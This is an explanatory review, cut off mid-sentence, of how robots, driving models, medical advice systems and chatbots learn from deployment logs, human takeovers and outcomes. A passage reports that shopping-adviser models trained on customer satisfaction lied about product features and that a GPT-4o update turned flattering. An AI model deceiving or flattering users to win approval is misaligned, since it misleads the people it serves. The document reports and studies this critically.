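# Learning from expert corrections and outcomes in deployment, and the danger of recording only successes

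## What feedback from live use contains

A deployment log is a stored record of what an AI system did in everyday use, how people responded, and what happened afterward. It may show that a person took the controls from a robot, a doctor declined a suggested drug, a programmer deleted the code an assistant wrote, or a patient recovered or came back sicker. Developers of robots, coding assistants and chat systems now train new versions of their models on these logs.

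The robotics company Physical Intelligence works this way. One of its robots makes espresso, which includes picking up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) and locking it into the machine. An early version struggled with the locking, probably because it had gripped the portafilter at the wrong angle some time before. As Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains, an expert watches the robot at work and, when it makes a mistake, takes over by teleoperation, driving the arms directly to show how to recover. Suppose the operator steps in at the espresso machine. A full log of the episode would hold:

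- the situation: images from the robot's three cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers
- the proposed action: the movement the model was about to make
- the executed action: the movement the arms made under the operator's control
- who was in control at each moment, and what prompted the takeover
- the result: whether the robot served a double espresso within 200 seconds without dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee

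Real logs often leave out some of the feedback from live use. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) store the action sent to the robot at each step and whether a human or the model produced it. They keep only episodes that an operator has confirmed as successful. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes a fuller log, with the robot's own action at each correction, who made the correction, and a copy of the model before every update.

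The field for who was in control separates the robot's own successes from those that needed an operator's help. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on the job, teams of one robot and one operator completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, although the robots alone had low success rates at the start. A log of only the final results would have made the robots look nearly perfect. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend logging the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed parts of an episode separately. An episode that needed a takeover still counts as assisted, even if the robot finishes the job alone.

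### How trainers use a log

A policy is the rule that picks an action or answer in a given situation, and here it is almost always a trained model. Trainers have two main ways to change it. In imitation, which language-model developers call supervised fine-tuning, they give the model situations and the actions somebody took in them, and adjust it until it tends to produce the same actions. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, the trainer scores what happened with a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning can do without the examples of good actions that imitation needs, but it needs a score that tracks what people want.

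The reward can be very simple. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, the technical paper behind the espresso robot, use

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The total for a successful episode is minus the number of steps it took, so a quick success beats a slow one and any success beats a failure. The difficulty is that the decisive number arrives at the end. If the portafilter will not go in, the fault may lie in the grip and not in the pushing. Trainers deal with this by estimating each action's advantage, which is how much better it should turn out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation.

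Data is on-policy if it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the coding-tool company Cursor releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use. For example, a policy trained only on neatly laid-out towels faces distribution shift when somebody hands it a crumpled one.

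### Takeovers, rejections and outcomes

A takeover provides examples of what to do instead in a situation the policy's own actions led to. Espresso robots of this kind receive commands fifty times a second, so even a ten-second correction yields hundreds of actions to imitate. What the policy should learn from them depends on why the operator stepped in. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot washing a cup, where the operator may be preventing the robot from dropping the cup, repositioning it or finishing the wash. Pulling the arm back to protect the cup helps train the robot to avoid damage but is a poor example of how to wash.

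A rejected recommendation is thinner evidence. Somebody did not want what the system offered, and often the log contains nothing about what would have been right. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a record for medical advice systems that includes the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken and the later outcome. A modification is the most useful response for training, because it pairs the recommendation with a related alternative that the clinician preferred. They list five reasons for overriding a recommendation:

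- the clinician knows something that is not in the patient's chart
- the clinician has the same information and disagrees
- there is no time or staff to act on the advice now
- a clinic protocol requires something else
- the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out

Only disagreement based on the same information is direct evidence that the recommendation was bad, and clinicians do not normally record which reason applied. The paper, from a company called Altitude, offers a framework but no results, so it is still unclear how well software could infer the reasons.

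Chat systems produce a similar record in words. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.51% of the messages, repeated the request without adding anything in 4.77%, and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25%. People seldom comment when an answer is good, so a user who stops replying may be content or may have given up.

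Outcome records state how a case ended, such as in a finished task, a repaid loan, or a confirmed diagnosis. They show whether an attempt succeeded, but not how to improve it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a shared policy on up to 96 robots whose operators reset the scene and marked each episode as a success or a failure. Because the mark did not show when a failure had begun, the method took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of each failed run, searched for similar moments in successful runs, and trained more heavily on the actions found there. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Outcome labels can thus improve a policy substantially without new corrections, though this one had already learned from demonstrations and takeovers.

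Outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. Cursor's users react to a suggested edit within an hour, but Singh and colleagues give the examples of blood pressure after 30 days and hospital admissions within 90 days. Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid the loan. This is called the selective labels problem.

The table compares these records with two older sources, web text and labelled examples. Labelled examples include robot demonstrations and model answers that paid annotators have rated.

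| Source | Who chose the cases | Do the model's own mistakes appear? | Are consequences known? | What is missing | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | Whoever wrote and published it | Rarely, and without a mark | Only where a writer reports them | Executable actions, and the user's own situation | Filtering |
| Labelled examples | Mostly the developer | Only if annotators work on the model's own output | Seldom beyond the label | Situations that demonstrators never get into | Expert time for every example |
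| Takeovers | The policy and the operator together | Yes, if the operator noticed them | For the corrected run only | What would have happened without the takeover | An operator on watch |
| Rejected recommendations | Users, by what they bring to the system | Yes, mixed with good advice that people declined | Sometimes, later | The reason, and often the right answer | Little to collect, more to interpret |
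| Outcome records | Users, and any earlier decision that let the case go ahead | Yes, if the log keeps failures | Yes, often late | Which step went wrong, and what to do instead | Waiting, checking and resetting |

### Why static data lacks the model's own errors

The people who make demonstrations are good at the task, so they rarely get into the situations a beginner would. A robot that has learned by imitation still makes small errors. If it puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place, the scene differs a little from anything in its training data and a larger error becomes more likely, a problem called compounding error. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with chess. Somebody who studies a grandmaster's games sees very strong moves, but in positions that a novice will hardly ever reach. Playing one's own games gives practice in the relevant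 positions, but the only feedback is a win or a loss.

Physical Intelligence considers the problem much less serious for language models, which produce a static output, than for robots. Thinking Machines, however, describes the same drift in language models that learn from another model's answers, and finds it worst on long sequences. The two views are compatible if the severity depends on how many steps build on earlier ones. In that case, a coding assistant that runs dozens of commands in a row would be more like the espresso robot than a chatbot answering a single question.

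Gu and colleagues found that training on live data gave better results than training on an equal amount of new demonstrations. They compared the two on four two-armed tasks, including folding towels and packing a chain into a box. They ran only twenty trials per task for each method, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction fits the explanation that new demonstrations mostly add situations like the ones already in the dataset.

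Simulation is the other remedy. It works well for coding, where a developer can reproduce the computer almost exactly. Jackson and colleagues point out that the person directing the assistant is much harder to reproduce, and that live use removes the need to simulate that person.

### Why live data depends on the model and its supervisors

A log's contents depend on which policy was running and which people were watching it. Gao and colleagues cite AutoRT, a robot data-collection project in which attempts succeeded 82% of the time under human teleoperation, 21% of the time under scripted control and less than 5% of the time under a learned model called RT-2. Pooling those attempts without marking their origin would produce a success rate that described none of the three methods.

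The model can even get into the corrections themselves. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* some simulated users only nudge the robot, so the log stores a blend of two actions:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{exp}}$$

Here $a^{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot would have done, $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the user wanted, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the "human" correction is 70% the robot's own action, which reflects what earlier users taught it. Nobody could later separate the user's contribution from the robot's unless the log included the robot's proposed action.

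People's habits and circumstances also shape the record. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They also argue that a doctor paid per visit has a reason to refer a heart patient to a specialist, whereas a doctor paid for results would start the recommended drug. Jin and colleagues expect chat users to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Last year's log may therefore be a poor guide to this year's users, even if the model hasn't changed.

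### Expert corrections, user approval and true outcomes

In robot learning, an expert is usually someone practised at teleoperation whose actions the trainers accept as targets. Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as a good action during training. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but concede that experts "cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions". For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew teleoperation supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The researchers scored each action with a reference function that estimated its long-run value, and the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The group was small and the robots were simulated, but *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, also treats interventions as mixed in quality.

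In medicine the expert is a clinician, whose agreement with a recommendation may not reflect informed judgment. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation for a heart drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's results and accepts. A newly trained nurse practitioner declines, having never started a patient on the drug. A third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of all recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the internist's vote is informed. Chat users know best what they wanted, but often can't judge whether the answer is true.

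A trial in Kenya measured several of these things. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without advice from a large language model. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if all 82 alerts that the panel rated neutral or worse were among those 232, the officers still rejected 150 pieces of good advice. A developer who treated every rejection as a model error in training would have taught the model to stop giving such advice.

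In the trial, the panel approved of most of the AI advice, but the officers often did not take it. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 both with and without the advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the advice and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

Approval and outcome can also move in opposite directions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping advisers and had a larger model play the customer. The customer's true benefit was −1 for a purchase that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When the advisers were trained on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose steadily while true benefit fell below zero. One adviser told a customer who needed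 an 8K screen that two televisions had one, when neither did. When the customer saw a simulated result of the purchase before giving feedback, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

OpenAI saw a milder version of this with real users. In April 2025 it updated its GPT-4o model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward in training. The model became flattering and too ready to validate people's doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the clicks.

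Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they need checking too. In Kenya about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the AI, so one patient's recovery is very weak evidence that the advice was good. Gao and colleagues describe a robot grasping project that judged success by comparing pictures of a bin before and after each attempt, and the comparison misclassified some successful grasps. Robot logs can also mark an episode as failed because a camera froze or because the robot dropped a cup, but only the dropped cup is evidence about the policy.

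## Learning from human takeovers of robots

A takeover shows trainers what actions a person took and when they stepped in. The oldest methods use only the actions. Newer ones also learn from the timing, the long stretches when nobody stepped in, and whether the episode succeeded. All of them address compounding error.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this compounding can get. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and count a mistake as a cost of 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert's, in the situations that the expert gets into. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's own policy, then

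$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The factor of $T^2$ arises because the policy can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps, each with probability $\epsilon$, and one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. For some tasks the extra cost does grow this fast.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the policy has an error rate of 1%. The bound allows 100 extra mistakes, which is every step of the task, so it rules nothing out. The number to expect depends on what happens after a slip:

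- If the policy recovers at once and keeps its 1% error rate, it makes 1 mistake on average.
- If it slips with a probability of 1% at each step, independently, and gets everything wrong from the first slip onward, it makes about 37.
- Ross and colleagues also cite a case in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. A wrong item leads to more wrong items until another slip happens to put things right. The formula for that case gives about 29.

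With no recovery, a 10-step task has about 0.5 expected mistakes and a 20-step task about 2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the mistakes. The growth slows in longer tasks, since a task can't contain more mistakes than steps.

The bound is much better if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Suppose that one wrong action, after which the expert does the rest of the task, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Then

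$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

For the 100-step task with $u = 1$, this allows only 1 extra mistake. If the expert may need five steps to recover, $u$ is about 5, which allows about 5 extra mistakes. The number of extra mistakes now grows in proportion to the length of the task, but only if the expert can recover from what the policy did. If a robot drops a glass and it breaks, the expert can't undo the mistake. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the number of extra mistakes can again grow with the square of the task's length. An error rate of 1% is also harder to reach in the situations the policy encounters, which are more varied and often stranger than the expert's.

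### The DAgger loop

To get a low error rate in those situations, a trainer needs to know what the expert would do in them. Ross and colleagues collect this information with a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the trainer trains a first policy to copy the expert.
2. The policy performs the task, and the log records the situations it gets into.
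3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The trainer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the trainer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A policy that only copied a human's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy that copied it often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from its training data. DAgger put Mario in that position, recorded what the planner would do there,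 and taught the policy to get out.

The planner could label thousands of situations without getting tired or confused, but a person controlling a real machine has more trouble.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

With DAgger on a real car, a human expert has to turn the steering wheel as if driving while the policy controls the car. In another version of DAgger, control switches between the two at random, so the car responds to the wheel only some of the time. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that both arrangements degrade the expert's labels, because people steer by feeling how the car reacts. A driver who senses a lag may start to overcorrect.

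In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy drive and takes over when the car's situation looks unsafe. The person keeps full control until the car is safe again, then returns control to the policy. The training data consists of the original demonstrations plus the person's actions during these recoveries.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. Every method began with a policy trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions and then went through five more rounds of training, most of which added 2,000 actions. They also ran a real car among simulated obstacles, where the policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. There were only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result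 as a sign that the method deserves more testing. They add that it doesn't suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly notice danger and react.

Most later work on takeovers, including the work on the espresso robot, uses this arrangement. But HG-DAgger discards all the actions the policy took by itself, which make up most of a deployment log.

### Learning from the rest of the log

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sort all the actions in a log into four classes: demonstrations, human actions during a takeover, robot actions shortly before a takeover, and all other robot actions. Their system, Sirius, still trains by imitation, but an action of class $c$ counts with the weight

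$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the log and $P^*(c)$ is the share that the trainers want it to have. They raise the takeovers to half of the total, leave demonstrations at their real share, cut the robot actions shortly before a takeover to zero, and give the other robot actions what is left. Suppose a log consists of 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% actions shortly before takeovers and 65% other robot actions. Each takeover action then counts five times, each demonstrated action once, and each ordinary robot action a little less than half.

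"Shortly before" means the last 15 actions, or about two seconds, which is roughly how long the operator in the study took to react. A slower operator would leave some of the robot's bad actions in the training data. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robot Learning on the Job*, the journal version of the paper, that they keep the ordinary robot actions because these make training more stable. Without them, Sirius would be much the same as HG-DAgger, which did worse in several earlier studies.

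After three rounds on two simulated and two real tasks, Sirius had a success rate 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. The real tasks were inserting gears and packing coffee pods, with 32 test runs for each result. Liu and colleagues caution that each task had a single operator, whose skill and tolerance for risk may have shaped the data.

Liu and colleagues also tested which episodes to delete when storage runs out. In a nut-assembly task with over 3,000 episodes, they kept 500. Deleting the episodes with the fewest takeovers worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training took half as long. Deleting by age or at random did worse. The most useful episodes seem to have been those in which the robot struggled, although every episode ended in success because the operator stepped in when necessary. A reinforcement learning method did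 poorly on the same log, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in such data. An algorithm has trouble learning which situations lead to failure if no episode fails.

Sirius treats the human's actions as the best data in the log. But Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that a person can be good at noticing trouble but bad at getting out of it. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes to avoid a crash. That is better than crashing, but the car should learn to avoid getting into that position.

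RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses human takeovers as the reward signal. The robot's last action before a takeover gets −1 and every other action gets 0. The algorithm optimises for as few takeovers as possible, and because it accounts for later rewards, it can learn to change actions that came well before the takeover. It doesn't need a reward for the task or have to copy the human's corrections.

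Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors whose skill they could set, on a scale where a very good policy scores 100. With a hopping robot and a supervisor who scored only about 15, HG-DAgger reached 25 and RLIF reached 108. The supervisors judged the robot's actions with a separate measure of long-run value, so they could be much better at judging actions than at controlling the robot. With a walking robot and a supervisor who scored about 20, RLIF reached 103 when the supervisor took over in response to actions they judged poor, but only 19 when the takeovers came at random.

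On a real robot with a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, reaching 100% success after six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets. It also reached 95% success on unfolding a cloth. So the timing of takeovers provides enough information to learn at least some real tasks if the operator's judgment is sound. If the operator misses a mistake, RLIF treats it as harmless.

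RLIF gives every step without a takeover the same reward, whether the operator was delighted or barely satisfied. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, instead model why people step in. They imagine a household robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter. Most people would stop it if the jar were glass, but might not bother if it were plastic. They would also leave the robot alone if they expected it to slow down in time. In the model, the probability of a takeover in situation $s$ is

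$$p(\text{takeover} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\big(Q(s, a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}[Q(s, a')] - c\big)$$

Here $a_h$ is what the person would do, $Q$ is the long-run value of an action, $\hat{\pi}$ is what the person expects the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the result into a probability. A takeover is likely if the person's own action seems better than what they expect from the robot by more than $c$.

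MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do, to predict both when the person steps in and what they then do. If the person doesn't step in, the action they expected from the robot was probably not much worse than their own choice. This lets the policy learn something from the periods when nobody steps in without simply copying the robot's actions.

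In simulation, MILE beat or matched HG-DAgger, Sirius and RLIF, but it had an advantage because the simulated people decided when to take over according to MILE's own model. In a more convincing test with a real person, a robot arm had to put a block through a matching hole in a box. After four rounds of three episodes each, the arm trained with MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods barely improved.

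Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the robot. MILE predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. The model has two weaknesses. It bases its predictions only on the current moment, although people often wait to see whether a robot will recover on its own, and it assumes that supervisors have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

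### How RECAP combines corrections with outcomes

RECAP is the method that trained the espresso robot. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL means reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence released it in November 2025, and a revised paper appeared at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written command and puts out movements. Amin and colleagues train it as follows:

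1. They pre-train the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They also train a value function, a second model that estimates how well an episode is going.
2. They train a copy of the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robot practises the task. It does some episodes alone, and in others an operator watches and takes over when necessary.
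4. People mark each episode as a success or a failure.
5. They update the value function with all the data collected for the task so far, and use it to tag the robot's actions as good or bad.
6. They train the policy on all the data, with the tags, and return to step 3.

The reward described earlier is −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure. From any moment in a successful episode, the remaining rewards therefore add up to minus the number of steps left. For a failed episode, the sum is far lower. The value function learns to predict this sum from the images and the command. Since some tasks take much longer than others, Amin and colleagues rescale the sums for each task to lie between −1 and 0. They divide this range into 201 bins, and the value function predicts the probability of each bin.

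The advantage of an action then comes from comparing the predictions before and after it:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $V$ is the predicted sum. To see how this works, leave out the rescaling and suppose that the robot is about to pick up the portafilter, with 6,000 steps to go according to the value function. That is two minutes at fifty steps a second. One second later the robot is holding the portafilter at a bad angle, and the prediction has risen to 6,500 steps. The advantage is −50 − 6,500 + 6,000 = −550. If the robot had gripped it well and the prediction had fallen to 5,900, the advantage would have been +50. The bad grip gets the blame even though the trouble only shows up later.

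An action is labeled positive if its advantage is above a threshold set for each task, and negative otherwise. In pre-training, the threshold is the 30th percentile of the values predicted for that task. The policy receives the label as text in its input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and learns which actions go with each label. In deployment, the input always includes the positive label, to steer the robot toward the kinds of actions that were labeled positive in training. The value function is no longer needed, and the label doesn't slow the robot down.

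Amin and colleagues always give human corrections the positive tag, much as DAgger treats the expert's labels as correct, though they could have used the estimated advantage here too. They acknowledge that corrections vary in quality and that taking over in the middle of a task can disrupt it. They think corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot something it would not have tried. In their announcement, they also say that corrections are of limited help in making a robot fast and consistent, which takes practice.

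Each round starts again from the pre-trained policy and value function rather than the previous round's versions, so the robot's experience carries over only through the data. Amin and colleagues found that restarting this way helped prevent drift, the gradual build-up of unwanted changes from round to round. A round takes about 200 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, with a range of 20 to 520 hours.

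The methods in this table use the same log in quite different ways:

| Method | Robot actions just before a takeover | Human actions during it | Other robot actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Copied | Discarded |
| Sirius | Weight of zero | Copied, with extra weight | Copied, with less weight |
| RLIF | −1 for the last one | Kept as experience, good or bad | Reward of 0 |
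| MILE | Used to learn why people step in | Copied | Used to learn why people don't step in |
| RECAP | Tagged by estimated advantage | Always tagged positive | Tagged by estimated advantage |

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on 5-to-15-minute tasks involving espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes. They measured the success rate and the throughput, or successes per hour. For the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied clothes, adding practice data more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures, compared with training for the task on demonstrations alone. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. The robots practised and were tested in the same setting, so these figures don't show how well the improvement would carry over to a different kitchen or factory.

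For the boxes, each of two rounds added 600 episodes in which the robot worked alone and 360 in which an operator could take over. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. In the end, the robot completed both the folding and the labelling within its ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. Most remaining failures happened because time ran out.

T-shirt folding also improved over two rounds of 300 episodes each, without any human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and throughput rose by 50% overall. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 episodes, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that RECAP can remove a particular fault by learning from outcomes, but it isn't evidence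 about takeovers.

Amin and colleagues also trained a version for folding T-shirts and shorts on only demonstrations and corrections. It did worse than the full method, which adds the robot's solo practice. They say that whether corrections or solo practice helps more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. Their experiments give stronger evidence for solo practice than for corrections, because the box test used both and did not separate their effects.

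They used the same laundry task to compare RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, a method that also estimates advantages but uses them as weights. Actions with a low advantage count for little or nothing, so the policy mostly imitates the good ones. RECAP keeps the bad actions and labels them as bad. Both methods trained on the same data, including episodes from robots that RECAP had already improved. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but its robots were much slower than RECAP's. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was stable only if each update changed the policy very little, and it did not perform well. This is only one task, but the result suggests that labelled bad actions are worth keeping.

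RECAP still relies heavily on people to mark outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene after each episode. The robot finds new methods only through random variation in its movements or when an operator shows it one, because it has no way to search for better ones deliberately. Amin and colleagues add that the threshold and the rule for tagging corrections worked well in practice but may not be the best choices.

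### Robots that request a takeover

In all of these methods, someone has to watch the robot and decide when to step in. Kelly and colleagues had already looked for a way to predict that decision. They trained several copies of the driving policy and measured how much the copies disagreed, which they called doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and used the average over the last quarter of the takeovers as a threshold. Simulated cars that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. Kelly and colleagues suggested that a car could hand control to a more cautious system when doubt was high.

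*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) lets a two-armed robot decide when to call its operator and when to take control back. The robot plans a short series of movements at a time. Before carrying them out, it searches a memory of earlier training episodes for similar moments and compares the planned movements with those recorded then. It hands over control after two checks in a row in which the scene looks unfamiliar or the movements differ too much from those in memory. While the operator works, the robot keeps planning in the background, and it takes over again once its plans fit the memory.

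The thresholds for handing over control and taking it back are different, and both come from six successful demonstrations that the policy did not train on. With a single threshold, a small change in the scores could send control straight back to the operator.

Tang and Zhi compared this with takeovers that the operator started and ended, on seven tasks with 25 test runs each. The last column gives the extra time per task that the operator spent controlling the robot.

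| Training | Average success | Extra operator time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds, operator decides | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Two rounds, robot decides | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Letting operators choose when to take over gave better results on two of the tasks, but only by one test run in 25. Tang and Zhi think that operators who choose for themselves tend to stay in control after the problem is over, which adds examples of things the robot could already do. The table counts only time at the controls. An operator who waits for a call may be able to do something else in the meantime, which could save even more time if the calls are reliable.

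They tested the reliability with a robot that had to open a box. The robot called for help in all ten runs in which they moved the box by 5 cm, and in none of the ten normal runs. Two older systems missed some of the failures and called for help needlessly in 80% to 90% of the normal runs. The test covered only one kind of disturbance, and a call counted as being in time up to three seconds after the robot had failed to grasp the lid. That delay is acceptable for a robot that packs boxes but not for a car weaving between obstacles.

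## Takeovers that are late, needless or missing

People who supervise self-driving cars have little time to react, since a car at 54 km/h covers 45 metres in three seconds. They may take over too late, take over when the car is driving well, or fail to notice that it is driving badly. A model trained to imitate everything in the log learns these mistakes too.

### What imitation learns from a driver's mistakes

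Suppose a car is driving itself at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) toward a stationary van. The driver should brake after one second but brakes after three, and the car takes another three seconds to stop. It stops 67.5 metres from where it started. If the driver had braked on time, it would have stopped after 37.5 metres.

Driving models usually plan a path for the next several seconds, and imitation trains them to plan the path the car took. Here, that path is three seconds at full speed followed by three seconds of hard braking, so the model learns to keep driving toward the van and brake late. HG-DAgger and Sirius avoid this by ignoring the actions just before a takeover, but then the model gets no example of what it should have done in those seconds.

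Suppose the car starts to change lanes into a gap that is easily big enough, and a nervous driver needlessly steers it back. Imitating that takeover teaches the model to give up on sound lane changes. *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) collected takeovers from people in a driving simulator and treated each one as a situation that the model could not handle reliably, so it would count the abandoned lane change as the model's failure.

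Suppose the car passes much too close to a cyclist while the driver is looking at a phone. The driver doesn't take over, and nobody gets hurt. In a log of whole trips, this looks like ordinary driving, and training the model to imitate the log makes it more likely to do it again. If the company saves only the moments around takeovers, the close pass isn't in the log.

Even a well-timed takeover may not be a typical example of driving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* that people who act as a backup for an automated car behave differently from people who have been driving all along, and that their behaviour changes as the takeover goes on.

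### Moving corrections earlier

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to repair late and needless takeovers without labeling the recordings by hand. Their driving model takes in images from seven cameras and measurements from laser scanners. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, picks one and follows the start of it.

The model ran on production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai while drivers or safety testers supervised. Each vehicle saved data from the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. Ren and colleagues discarded recordings with missing sensor data or broken paths, which left 11,162 takeover segments containing about four million frames. In the raw logs, 35.8% of takeovers mainly involved navigation (such as a missed right turn), 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles.

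For each frame, the method builds a set of alternatives to the path that the car took. Some of these are the human's correction, moved earlier. Let $\mathbf{p}_t(s)$ be the car's position $s$ seconds after time $t$, measured from where it is at time $t$. The shifted path is

$$\tau_{t,j} = \big\{\, \mathbf{p}_t(0.1k + \Delta_j) - \mathbf{p}_t(\Delta_j) \,\big\}_{k=1}^{60}, \qquad \Delta_j = 0.5j \text{ seconds}, \quad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

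The formula skips the first $\Delta_j$ seconds of the recording and slides the rest back to the car's current position. In the van example, a shift of two seconds skips the first 30 metres. On the new path, the car starts braking after one second and stops after 37.5 metres. The path's last two seconds come from the log after the original six-second window.

The formula applies the human's steering and braking at a different point on the road, where they may not fit. A swerve that suited the road 30 metres further on may take the car off the road here. Ren and colleagues show this happening with some shifted paths for a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp. They also discard a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its direction by more than 30 degrees, and replace it with a random variation of the recorded path.

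The remaining alternatives come from the model's 32 proposed paths. The method keeps all of them and makes three variants of each by randomly stretching or shrinking it, both lengthwise and sideways. One variant might be the same turn taken more slowly. These paths are useful when the driver should not have taken over, or when the shifted corrections don't fit the road. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, there are 134 candidates.

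A second neural network, the scorer, then learns to rate each candidate for the scene. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

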